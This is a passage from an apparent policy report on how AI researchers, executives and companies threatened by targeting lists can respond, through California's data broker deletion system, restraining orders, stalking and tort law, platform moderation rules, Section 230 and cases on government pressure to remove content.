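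Brokers had to begin processing requests on 1 August 2026. At least once every 45 days, a broker must download the state's lists of requests, convert its records into the same coded form, delete any matches and report what it did. The process repeats because brokers constantly buy new data, so a single deletion would not last. A broker that fails to process a request faces a fine of $200 per person per day, and independent audits begin in 2028, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*.

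About 325,000 people had signed up by July. Manatt, a law firm, cites the agency as reporting more than 450,000 by about August, but Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live* gives 345,000. Even the higher figure is just over 1% of Californians. It is still a large change from the previous system, in which people had to contact each company separately and, as Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* reports, most brokers received few requests. The sign-up figures do not show how many addresses brokers have deleted.

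The largest gap concerns addresses. California's privacy law does not treat "publicly available" information, which includes information lawfully released from government records, as personal data. Many such records contain home addresses, so a broker can argue that it may keep an address it took from one of them. A person could therefore complete the process correctly, have brokers delete their shopping history and estimated income, and still find their address on sale. The system is also limited to California residents, and it does not apply to an activist who publishes a list of executives for free.

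The exemption may also help protect the law from a constitutional challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on selling records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing, so selling data can count as speech. But the Delete Act does not single out one group's addresses for protection, as West Virginia's law did. It also does not apply to public records, and it takes effect only when someone requests deletion. It should therefore be easier to defend than an address ban, though brokers could still use Urbanski's reasoning that publishing facts for money is ordinary protected speech.

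Other states are starting to regulate brokers too. A New Jersey law that took effect in June 2026 bans some sales of sensitive data, but regulators have delayed its registration requirement until spring 2027, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

Deletion probably helps the least famous people most, and a published list probably adds most to their risk. If fewer companies sold a safety researcher's address, it would be harder for someone compiling a list to find. Deletion requests work best before anyone has a reason to look for the address, because a broker can delete its own records but not the copies its customers have already bought.

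## What legal steps can a threatened researcher, executive or company take?

Deleting an address from a broker's files does not stop a hostile stranger who already has it. A person in California who learns they are on a targeting list can go to the police, ask a judge for a restraining order against the author, or sue. These steps work fairly well against a known person who has made a threat or turned up at the door, but badly against an anonymous author who has only published names.

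### Reporting to the police and the FBI

A police spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the city's officers interview people on all sides of an incident, then decide whether they have probable cause for a citation or an arrest. The usual state charge is criminal threats, under section 422 of the Penal Code. Prosecutors must prove that the speaker threatened to kill or seriously injure someone, meant the words as a threat, and caused sustained fear. The words must also convey that the speaker will act immediately, which a bare list of names does not. The federal threat statute, section 875(c), requires neither immediacy nor fear, so it makes sense to report an online threat to the FBI as well.

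A police report can be useful even if it leads to no arrest, because a judge who later considers a restraining order will want dated evidence. The victim should save the whole post and its date before the author deletes it.

Police who find a list have no general legal duty to tell the people on it. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a student had told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned her before he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist may have a duty to protect an identifiable victim, but that the police had no such duty to her.

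Federal agencies have stricter internal rules. A 2015 directive requires US intelligence agencies, which include part of the FBI, to warn the intended victim if they acquire credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. They can skip the warning in some cases, for example if the person already knows of the danger. These rules generally don't give victims a claim for damages.

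The people named in the San Francisco document may well have been warned, but the evidence is thin. OraCore's *Altman Attack Suspect Named Other AI Leaders*, an article on a technology site, said that law enforcement had already warned them. The U.S. Attorney's Office did not mention warnings when it announced the charges. It did say that the document, titled "Your Last Warning", advocated killing AI chief executives and investors and asked others to join the writer's movement. The suspect was in custody by then, but he had allegedly emailed a version to other people, so there was still some reason to warn those named.

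### Restraining orders

California has three kinds of civil order that can help. A judge can issue a temporary version of each, usually lasting up to 21 days, before hearing from the other side. A longer order requires a hearing and "clear and convincing evidence", a standard between the "more likely than not" of an ordinary lawsuit and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

| Order | Who can ask for it | Longest term after a hearing |
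|---|---|---|
| Civil harassment order | The person harassed or threatened | Five years, renewable |
| Workplace violence order | An employer or union | Three years, renewable |
| Gun violence restraining order | Police, the gun owner's family or household, and some employers and co-workers of the gun owner | Five years, renewable |

**A civil harassment order** is the restraining order a researcher can seek alone. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the grounds are unlawful violence, a credible threat of violence, or a course of conduct that seriously alarms or harasses a specific person, serves no legitimate purpose and causes substantial emotional distress. Petitioners do not need a lawyer, and those who allege threats or stalking pay no filing fee. However, the judge may order the loser to pay the winner's legal costs.

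Judges read the word "seriously" in the statute literally. ABA Journal's *Lawyer's conduct must be 'seriously' annoying to warrant restraining order* describes a lawyer who accused another of yelling and glaring at her and serving her with bogus documents. An appeals court ruled that she was not entitled to a permanent order. A web page naming 20 people is even harder to describe as a course of conduct directed at one of them, and the statute excludes constitutionally protected activity. But a single statement can be enough if it threatens violence.

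An employer can seek a **workplace violence order** on behalf of its staff. The statute, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1961* (2026), defines a credible threat as a "knowing and willful" statement or course of conduct that would make a reasonable person fear for their safety, or their immediate family's, and that serves no legitimate purpose. The definition does not mention whether the speaker knew that people might take his words as a threat, but *Counterman* requires that awareness in a criminal case. Birnholtz and Kugler found that most state courts had not applied *Counterman* to protective orders, so an employer may be able to win an order over words that would not support a conviction.

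Besides ordinary employees, the statute covers contractors and volunteers who work at the employer's site, and members of the board of directors, some of whom apparently appeared in the San Francisco document. It doesn't cover investors, who would have to seek their own orders. An employee who doesn't want to attract more attention may decline to be named, and the employer can still proceed for colleagues. But the threat must be one that someone could reasonably expect the speaker to carry out at the workplace, and a list of home addresses doesn't fit that requirement well.

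Until now, employers have also needed a particular employee who was threatened or harassed. That was a problem for OpenAI in November 2025. According to Fortune (2026), callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, had threatened to go to several of the company's San Francisco offices and "murder people". The alleged threat prompted a lockdown at OpenAI but did not name any employee.

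A law enacted in September 2026 closes this gap. From January 2027, an employer can ask for an order that protects everyone at a site and can forbid a person to contact or approach it. The courts have until 2028 to produce the forms. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1961 (Ahrens)* (2026) explains that school administrators sponsored the bill, and that local governments supported it after bomb threats and suspicious mail had frightened county election staff. A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 2179* (2026), requires courts to let parties and witnesses appear remotely, so a researcher need not sit in the same room as the person they fear.

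A workplace restraining order may not prohibit constitutionally protected speech, and the accused person can cross-examine the employer's witnesses at the hearing, as SHRM, an association of human resources managers, explained after an appeals court ruling in a San Francisco case. In *Technology Credit Union v. Rafat*, an appeals court reversed a credit union's order against one of its members because the evidence did not show a credible threat, HRD's *California Court of Appeal reverses workplace violence restraining order* reports.

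Judges are more willing to grant an order after physical contact or a confrontation. In April 2026 an appeals court upheld an order against an anti-abortion activist who had bumped a clinic employee with his stomach outside the gates while trying to stop her from interrupting a conversation. He must stay 100 yards from the clinic for three years, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Workplace Order Banning Abortion Protestor Based on Act Outside Clinic Is Proper* (2026). This is an uncomfortable precedent for protesters outside AI companies, because the order also keeps him from speaking to patients outside the clinic.

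Another court upheld an order against Neill Niblett, a county fire department mechanic who had shouted at an assistant chief from so close that he spat on him. Niblett had also alluded to a case in which one firefighter shot another dead (Proskauer's *County of Los Angeles v. Niblett, 116 Cal. App. 5th 454 (2025)* (2026)). As in Hal Turner's case, reminding someone of another person's violence counted against the speaker, but Niblett did so to a colleague he had already confronted.

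**A gun violence restraining order** takes away a person's firearms and forbids him to buy more. Someone threatened by a stranger cannot request one directly and has to persuade the police to do it. San Francisco Police Department's *26-029 Gun Violence Restraining Order (GVRO)* says officers can phone a judge from the scene and get an emergency order if there is reasonable cause to believe that the person poses an immediate danger with a gun and that less restrictive measures will not work. After a hearing, the ban can last from one to five years. The notice gives a school shooting threat on social media as an example, but also says officers are not required to seek an order.

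The order can also cover guns owned by someone who has made no threats. Davis Vanguard's *California Appeals Court Upholds Firearm Surrender Orders after Mass Shooting Threats* (2026) describes a father who lost his guns because he had failed to keep them from a son who had threatened a school shooting.

This remedy seems well suited to the case of the man who told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". In 2025 Anthropic told police that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", Common Dreams reported. But an officer seeking this remedy has to give the judge facts, and Anthropic's summary is much weaker evidence than the messages it withheld.

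### The order protecting OpenAI's offices

No news report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a restraining order that an AI company sought for itself. The best-known order protecting OpenAI came from a criminal case. After repeated blockades of its headquarters, prosecutors charged three Stop AI members with trespass, and a judge ordered one of them, Guido Reichstadter, to stay away from the premises. Police later arrested him outside the building for allegedly violating the order, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*.

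The other two defendants were Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn. Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with trespassing, unlawful assembly and obstructing business, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office welcomed the jury's verdict against her over the February 2025 blockade.

A company gets much of the benefit of a restraining order from such a case without filing anything, but it does not control how the case proceeds. Particle News' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco* reports that the defence subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify, and that a judge left the trial judge to decide whether he had to. The activists wanted him to testify so that he would have to answer their claim that he was endangering humanity.

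### Federal stalking law

The federal stalking statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2261A, is the law behind the two stalking counts against Luigi Mangione. For online conduct, prosecutors must prove that the defendant:

- used the internet, the mail or another interstate service;
- intended to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to watch them for one of those purposes;
- engaged in a course of conduct, meaning at least two acts with a continuing purpose; and
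- put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or caused, tried to cause, or could reasonably be expected to cause substantial emotional distress.

The maximum sentence is usually five years, or life if the victim dies. Months of updates about the same researcher could count as a course of conduct, but posting one list once does not.

Courts have struggled with the part about emotional distress, because harsh criticism is often distressing. In *United States v. Cassidy* (2011), a Maryland judge dismissed a case against a man who had posted thousands of tweets about a Buddhist leader. The judge compared the tweets to notices on a board, which the leader could choose not to read, unlike phone calls to her home. In *United States v. Sryniawski* (2022), the Eighth Circuit reversed the conviction of a man who had sent offensive emails to a candidate for the Nebraska legislature,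 because the emails were not threats or any other kind of unprotected speech.

The Third Circuit upheld a conviction the same year in *United States v. Yung*, but only after reading the statute narrowly. After Georgetown's law school rejected him, Terence Yung ran an online campaign against the man who had interviewed him, including false obituaries of the man's son and advertisements that sent strangers to the family's house. The court held that the defendant must intend to put the victim in fear or to cause distress by threats, intimidation or something similar, and that an intent to annoy is not enough.

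*Counterman*, decided a year later, has probably changed little here because the statute already requires intent, which is harder to prove than recklessness. The decision also left open how far stalking law may punish posts that are not threats. Justice Sotomayor's opinion suggests one answer, since she thought that repeated, unwanted messages to one person raise fewer free speech problems than statements to the public. On that view, a man who emails a safety researcher her own address every night has little protection, while one who keeps a public page about her employer's failures has a great deal, even if each update upsets her.

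### Suing the author

Section 875(c) does not let victims sue, so a Californian on a list has to use state law. One possible claim is intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct and severe distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), where a television preacher had sued over a crude parody, the Supreme Court held that public figures bringing this claim must prove a knowingly or recklessly false statement of fact, as in a defamation case. An AI chief executive would have to do the same, which makes the claim very difficult to win.

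A little-known researcher is not much better off if the speech is about a public issue. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Court threw out damages that a jury had awarded to a dead marine's father after a church picketed near his son's funeral with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". Both decisions concern protected speech, so neither would bar a claim by a plaintiff who could prove a true threat.

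Invasion of privacy is usually a weaker claim. The tort of publishing private facts covers only facts that were private, and a home address often appears in public records. California's 2024 doxxing law suits this problem better, although it applies only if the publisher intended to cause imminent harm.

California also allows people to sue for stalking. The plaintiff must show a pattern of conduct intended to follow, alarm, harass or watch them, and reasonable fear or substantial distress. They must also show either a credible threat, usually after telling the defendant to stop, or a breach of a restraining order. Getting a restraining order can make a later lawsuit easier to win if the defendant violates it.

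### Early dismissal and anonymous authors

California's anti-SLAPP procedure, named for the "strategic lawsuit against public participation", lets defendants end weak lawsuits over public speech early. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech or protest on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show, usually before collecting evidence from the other side, that the claim has a reasonable chance of success. If the plaintiff cannot, the judge strikes the claim and the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees.

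Most pages about AI executives would easily pass the first part of this test. The main exception, from *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), is speech that is undeniably illegal. In that case, the California Supreme Court refused to protect a lawyer's demand that amounted to extortion. However, the parties usually dispute whether a menacing list is illegal. Respondents can also use the same motion against an employer's petition for a workplace order, as one did in a case before the Santa Barbara Superior Court.

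Plaintiffs often don't know whom to sue. They can file against a "John Doe" and ask the judge for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the account, but the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a company officer tried to identify people who had insulted her on a Yahoo message board. The appeals court held that, before the court will identify the poster, a plaintiff must make reasonable efforts to notify them and produce evidence for each element of the claim. She could not produce that evidence, because readers would have taken the insults as ranting.

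This rule protects employees and critics who would be silenced if any rich plaintiff could learn their names by filing a lawsuit. But it also hampers victims, who may be unable to get evidence of the author's intention without knowing who the author is. Prosecutors can usually obtain account records more easily, which is another reason to start with the police.

Suing can also expose the victim, because court records are generally public. Judges sometimes allow pseudonyms. In July 2026, a federal judge let a group of women sue xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, under pseudonyms over sexual deepfakes of them made with its Grok model. The judge found their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. A pseudonym is less useful to an executive whose name is already on the list.

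### Injunctions against publication

Most victims want a court order forbidding the author to publish anything more about them. An order that forbids speech before a court has finally found it unlawful is a prior restraint, and American judges almost never allow one. Such an order restricts speech more than punishment after publication does, because the person risks jail for contempt by speaking at all.

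The closest Supreme Court case is *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971). A Chicago neighbourhood group accused Jerome Keefe, an estate agent, of frightening white residents into selling their homes by telling them that black families were moving in. The group handed out leaflets in his suburb, some of which gave his home phone number and asked readers to call and urge him to stop. Illinois courts banned the leaflets to protect his privacy. The Supreme Court lifted the ban, holding that his interest in avoiding public criticism of his business practices did not justify it. An AI executive who asked for an injunction against a page of accusations would have to explain why their case is different.

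A judge may forbid someone to repeat speech that a court has already found unlawful. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), a woman had told customers of a neighbouring bar that it served tainted food, among other accusations. The California Supreme Court held that a judge could stop her from repeating the statements found defamatory at trial, but only if the order left her free to complain to the authorities. The order against the anti-abortion coalition in Oregon also came after a verdict, and it barred only publication with intent to threaten.

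A judge can order an author to take down a page that contains a proven threat, but cannot order the author to stop writing about the industry. Such an order might take years to obtain, and it does not remove copies other people have made.

Orders that do not restrict publication can be much faster. On 9 April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass and humiliate her. Edelson PC's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed by her lawyers in San Francisco, requested an emergency order. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until at least 6 May and to provide copies of his chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the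 account, so it had to do little to comply. The order was also much easier to grant than a ban on the man's posts because it left him free to write whatever he liked elsewhere.

### What an executive has that a researcher lacks

A chief executive can use private security without going to court. Meta reported spending about $27 million on Mark Zuckerberg's security and private flights in 2024, and Nvidia reported about $3.5 million for Jensen Huang's security and drivers in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Security can also produce evidence, as when a camera caught the licence plate of a car from which someone fired near Altman's house, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* (2026).

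Companies pay for intelligence as well as guards. Boguslaw found an Anthropic job advertisement offering $180,000 to $230,000 for a specialist to investigate threats to its employees. The guards who patrol its buildings earn far less. When guards at OpenAI and Anthropic authorised a strike in 2026, their union complained that they were paid $22 an hour. Anthropic told staff it was best to work from home.

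The executive's legal advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. Fame makes lawsuits harder to win, a subpoena can force the executive to testify in court, and a researcher can file for a civil harassment order alone and for free. The researcher's best resource is probably the employer, which can have its lawyers seek a workplace restraining order and pay for it. Daily Journal's *Need a workplace violence restraining order?* (2026) notes that employers can get these orders quickly but few use them.

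That leaves out people with no employer to act for them, such as an independent safety researcher or a small investor. They can ask for a harassment order once they know who is threatening them, but only the police may be able to help them find out.

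## What do platforms remove, and can they be held liable?

A person who cannot find out who wrote a targeting list can still ask the website hosting it to remove it. This is often the quickest remedy, because the large platforms forbid threats and most forbid posting a private home address. If the platform refuses, the person has almost no legal claim against it, because Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, protects online services from most liability for what their users post. The First Amendment also limits how hard officials may push a company to delete something.

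### Threats and calls for violence

Private companies can forbid far more speech than the government can. Meta's *Violence and incitement*, the policy for Facebook and Instagram, covers any statement of "an intention, aspiration or call for violence", including a hope. X's *Violent Content* (2025) bans "wishing, hoping or expressing desire for harm". A post hoping that an AI executive dies therefore violates the rules of both companies, though courts would usually treat it as protected speech. YouTube's *Harassment & cyberbullying policies* list a wish that a truck would hit somebody as an example of banned content. Reddit forbids content that "glorifies, incites or calls for violence", according to its *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, and Discord's *Community Guidelines* (2025) prohibit "direct, indirect, and suggestive threats".

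The messaging app Telegram's terms forbid promoting violence on publicly viewable channels, but not in private groups. The newsletter host Substack forbids material that advocates or threatens harm to other people.

Meta protects public figures slightly less than other people. It removes death threats against anyone, but it removes threats of serious injury against public figures only when they are credible. If the target is a little-known researcher, Meta removes threats of serious injury even when they are not credible, and the researcher can also have threats of minor violence removed by reporting them personally.

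Veiled threats are harder to judge, and Meta uses a two-part test for them. The post must contain a warning sign, such as a reference to a past act of violence or a hint that the author knows where someone lives, and there must be supporting context, such as a report from the target or the target's representative. A post that named an executive's street and mentioned Brian Thompson would meet the first requirement, but Meta might leave it up until the executive reported it. X usually limits the reach of coded incitement without deleting it, so the same post could stay online there.

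### Home addresses and the Oversight Board

Meta once allowed users to post a private address if it was already "publicly available". In 2021 it asked the Oversight Board, a panel it had set up to review its content decisions, whether this was right. The board's *Policy Advisory Opinion 2021-01*, published in February 2022, called on Meta to drop the exception. The Verge's *Oversight Board tells Meta to crack down on Facebook address doxxing* quotes the board as writing that sharing private addresses and images of homes was "a potentially serious violation". Roth's *Meta will no longer allow the sharing of 'publicly available' private home addresses* reports that Meta agreed in April 2022.

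Meta could decide to protect an address that anyone can look up, but a state that did so by law would have to defend the law in court.

Meta has since extended the ban. An earlier version covered outside links only if they led to a pin on a map. The current one, in Meta's *Privacy Violations*, covers a full private address "even if the information is in an off-platform link", so users cannot avoid it by linking to a list on another site. Meta makes exceptions for charitable causes, missing people and the official residences of senior officials. The policy's introduction still allows some private information that has appeared in news reports or court filings, which gives reviewers more discretion than the board's opinion suggests they should have.

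The rule also makes it hard to use Facebook to organise a protest at a private home, even when the protest would be lawful. Meta also forbids the organisers to identify the street or postcode, or the town if it has fewer than 50,000 residents. The exception for official residences does not help critics of AI companies, because chief executives live in private houses.

X also bans home addresses and may remove them "even if they are publicly available", according to X's *Private Content* (2024). X does not treat names or workplaces as private. Anyone can report a clearly abusive post, but in other cases X may wait to hear from the person concerned or their lawyer.

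Other platforms' rules depend more on what the poster meant or where the address came from. YouTube bans "non-public" personal information but exempts facts that are widely available, so people could dispute whether the ban covers an address in property records. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) reproduces rules that defined doxxing as publishing personal information "with malicious intent", which moderators inferred from captions and hashtags. TikTok was due to replace those rules on 24 September 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026).

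Discord forbids sharing personal details without consent and "compiling doxxes for others". However, its *Doxxing Policy Explainer* adds that the person doing so must intend to cause harm, so users cannot be sure which version moderators apply. Reddit and Substack also forbid posting someone's private details.

### Praise for attackers

The people who called Daniel Moreno-Gama a hero probably broke the rules of several platforms. TikTok's 2025 rules barred "praising acts of violence". Discord bans glorifying the perpetrators of violence, and its *Violence and Graphic Content Policy Explainer* warns that the company may act against accounts merely for being in servers devoted to such content.

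Some platform rules may not cover praise for the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, because nobody was hurt. YouTube bans "reveling in or mocking the death or serious injury" of a person, and the attack caused neither. X bans glorifying violence "where harm occurred", and a burnt gate may or may not count as harm. But X's *Violent and hateful entities policy* (2023) also forbids promoting the "perpetrators of violent attacks", and X threatens immediate, permanent suspension for doing so. It makes an exception for news and education.

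Reddit has told reporters that manifestos about violent acts break its rules, though users may discuss them. TikTok banned manifestos linked to people who commit "mass or serial violence", which does not clearly describe a man accused of one attempted murder. These rules would not have affected the manifesto that Moreno-Gama allegedly emailed to his former college, because email providers do not moderate private messages in this way.

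### Which lists the rules would catch

Platforms cannot act on a planning list that stays on its author's computer. A list posted as part of a call to violence breaks almost every platform's rules, whether or not a prosecutor could prove solicitation.

Platform rules matter most for a bare list of addresses, because that is where the law is weakest. Meta and X can remove such a list without judging its author's intent. Moderators who have to look for malice in the caption, as TikTok's did, might leave up a list that has no caption.

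A public list of accusations without addresses should stay up under the platforms' written rules. YouTube allows debate about the "CEOs of major multinational corporations", and TikTok allowed harsher criticism of public figures, including business leaders. But platforms are not bound by their rules the way courts are bound by statutes, and James Harr lost accounts over playing cards that a judge later held to be protected speech. YouTube also reserves the right to penalise a creator who exposes someone to physical danger because of "the local social or political context". After an attack on one AI executive, YouTube could apply that provision to a video naming others.

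AI chatbots raise a different problem because they can help a user compile a list. In its public Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models to refuse requests for private information and not to help build a dossier on a private individual. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to harass people or invade their privacy. A model can still discuss an executive's public conduct, so these policies mostly protect home details and less prominent staff. They have no effect on someone who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

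### How well platforms enforce their rules

TikTok (2025) reported that automated systems made over 85% of the removals under its guidelines, and that 99% of those removals came before anyone complained. These figures do not show how many violations TikTok missed or how many lawful posts it deleted by mistake. They are also a poor guide to how TikTok handles targeting lists, since it reserves automatic removal for clear cases such as nudity and sends doubtful ones to human moderators, who have to decide what the author meant.

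The evidence is better on what stays online. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its speech rules and cut back automated enforcement. WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* describes a study of nearly 8 million comments on lawmakers' Facebook posts from the six months before and after the change. The researchers used an AI system to flag comments that probably broke Meta's current rules. Flagged violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, and flagged bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900.

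The fourfold rise is large, but the relaxed rules may not explain all of it, because the study compared two periods in one country's politics and people may have become angrier with their representatives between them. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025, which does not address the finding about threats. Even so, researchers collected 7,600 comments that broke the rules and were still online.

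Meta made the changes partly because it thought it was deleting too much. It estimated in January 2025 that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. If a platform relaxes its enforcement to avoid removing lawful criticism, it will also leave up more threats, and no company has published figures showing how it balances the two for lists of names.

Rules about links are particularly crude. In 2026, Meta reportedly blocked links to a website that names immigration agents. Meta cannot delete a single entry from someone else's site, so it has to either allow the link or block all the content it leads to, including any accusations that Meta's own rules would permit.

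### Suing the platform

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. An early case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), applied this rule to something close to doxxing. An anonymous user had advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran received a flood of abuse, including death threats, and repeatedly asked AOL to remove the messages. The Fourth Circuit held that he could not sue AOL, even though AOL knew about the messages.

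The judges reasoned that if a complaint created liability, a service would delete whatever anyone complained about. This argument is strong for AI executives, since a company with good lawyers could otherwise get most criticism of its leaders removed by sending letters. The drawback is that a researcher who reports a list of home addresses has no right in the United States even to an answer, while the European Union's Digital Services Act requires one.

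A court order against the author of a post may not force the platform to remove it. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had obtained an order against the author of a defamatory Yelp review, but the California Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected Yelp from having to take the review down. Section 230 does not protect a platform from federal criminal law, or from claims about material it wrote itself.

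A plaintiff who got past Section 230 would usually still have to show that the platform did something wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism, arguing that the companies knew the group used their services and did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the companies had treated the group's posts like any others, and that failing to remove them did not amount to knowingly giving substantial help with the attack. A platform that leaves up a list of AI leaders is in a similar position, unless its staff help an attacker.

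### Feeds as speech, and the Buffalo shooting

Platforms have a second defence under the First Amendment. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a company choosing what to include in a feed is expressing itself, as a newspaper editor is, and that the government may not impose its idea of "the right balance of private expression". On that reasoning, a state could not make Facebook carry a list of AI executives that Facebook wanted to delete.

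Both defences came up in lawsuits over the murder of ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022. Survivors and victims' relatives argued that social media companies had designed addictive products that fed racist and violent material to the teenage gunman. They framed this as product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for dangerous goods, because Section 230 does not cover a defect in the product. The defendants included Facebook, YouTube, Discord, Reddit and 4chan (Goldman, *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*).

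A trial judge let the suits go ahead in March 2024, but the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, dismissed them by three votes to two in July 2025, in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The majority reasoned that a feed must be either other people's speech, which Section 230 covers, or the platform's own, which the First Amendment covers. They wrote that allowing the suits would "result in the end of the Internet as we know it", according to Insurance Journal's *New York Court Blocks Suit Against Social Media Giants* (2025). The dissenters thought the families were suing over how the companies had built their products.

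The majority's reasoning seems too quick, because a company can be liable for some of its own speech, as a newspaper can be for printing a libel. The Third Circuit took a different view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), where a ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking challenge. It held that Section 230 did not cover the recommendations because they were TikTok's own speech, and it did not rule that the First Amendment barred the suit.

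The Buffalo case is now before New York's highest court, where the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief on 31 July (Knight Institute, *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). If the families win, platforms could become more cautious about recommending hostile lists to angry users, but they would still have a strong defence for merely hosting one.

### Laws that make platforms explain themselves

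Some states require disclosure instead of removal. California makes social media companies report on their terms of service twice a year or face a penalty of up to $15,000 a day, according to the California Attorney General's *AB 587*. The law originally required them to describe how they handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. X sued, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that those provisions probably violated the First Amendment. TikTok now leaves that material out of its reports, so the public learns how its moderation works in general but not how many threats it removed.

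New York passed a similar law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, and X sued again. In 2026 Judge John Cronan dismissed the suit, holding that the First Amendment "poses no obstacle" to the disclosures, according to the SDNY Blog. His ruling conflicts with the Ninth Circuit's approach, and an appeals court may have to choose between them.

A narrower California law may be more useful to people on lists. From January 2026, the California Legislature's *AB 2481* (2024) requires platforms to disclose their procedures for reporting threats. It does not require them to remove anything, but it should help someone who feels threatened find the right form.

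### When officials ask for removal

The Constitution allows police officers to ask platforms to remove dangerous posts, and they often do. It is harder to decide when a request becomes unlawful jawboning, meaning government pressure to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court called this informal censorship and ruled against the commission, even though the commission had no power to ban a book.

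*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had told them she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this was unconstitutional coercion if true. Courts look at the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

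*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same year, made such cases much harder to bring. Two states and several social media users alleged that Biden administration officials had pressed platforms to delete posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that they had no standing because they had not shown an injury that the officials had probably caused and that an injunction would fix. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before some of the contacts. This is a serious obstacle for someone whose list is removed, because nearly every platform has a rule that could explain the removal.

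Trump administration officials made the link between government pressure and an app's removal much easier to see by taking credit for it. ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let users report nearby sightings of immigration agents. On 2 October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced, "We reached out to Apple today demanding" its removal, and Apple took it off the App Store (EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026)). According to The Blaze, a conservative outlet, Bondi said the app was "designed to put ICE agents at risk just for doing their jobs". An AI company's allies in government could make the same argument about a list of its staff.

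Joshua Aaron, who developed the app, sued in December 2025. MediaPost's *Trump Admin Battles ICEBlock Creator Over App Store Ouster* reports that the government responded that he had made only vague allegations about what Bondi said to Apple. He then added details about officials' alleged threats, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*. In its April 2026 *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss*, the government still argued that he lacked standing.

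A similar case in Chicago has gone further. Kassandra Rosado, who ran a Facebook group for sightings of immigration agents, sued in February 2026 with the creator of Eyes Up, an app that Apple had removed. Judge Jorge Alonso granted them a preliminary injunction on 17 April. According to Gibson and Hefter (2026), in *Rosado v. Bondi*, he found that officials had demanded removal and hinted at prosecution if the companies refused. Engadget's *Judge sides with creators of banned ICE trackers* reports that he called the officials' posts "thinly veiled threats". In June the government asked him to dismiss the case, and it was still open at the end of the month.

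The order bars the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security from pressing Facebook and Apple to remove such groups and apps (Chicago Sun-Times, *Justice Department can no longer pressure Facebook, Apple to remove ICE-sighting apps*, 2026). It cannot force the companies to restore them, because the companies can choose what to carry and are not parties to the suit (Bloomberg Government, *Bondi, Noem Sued for 'Coercing' the Suppression of ICE Videos*, 2026).

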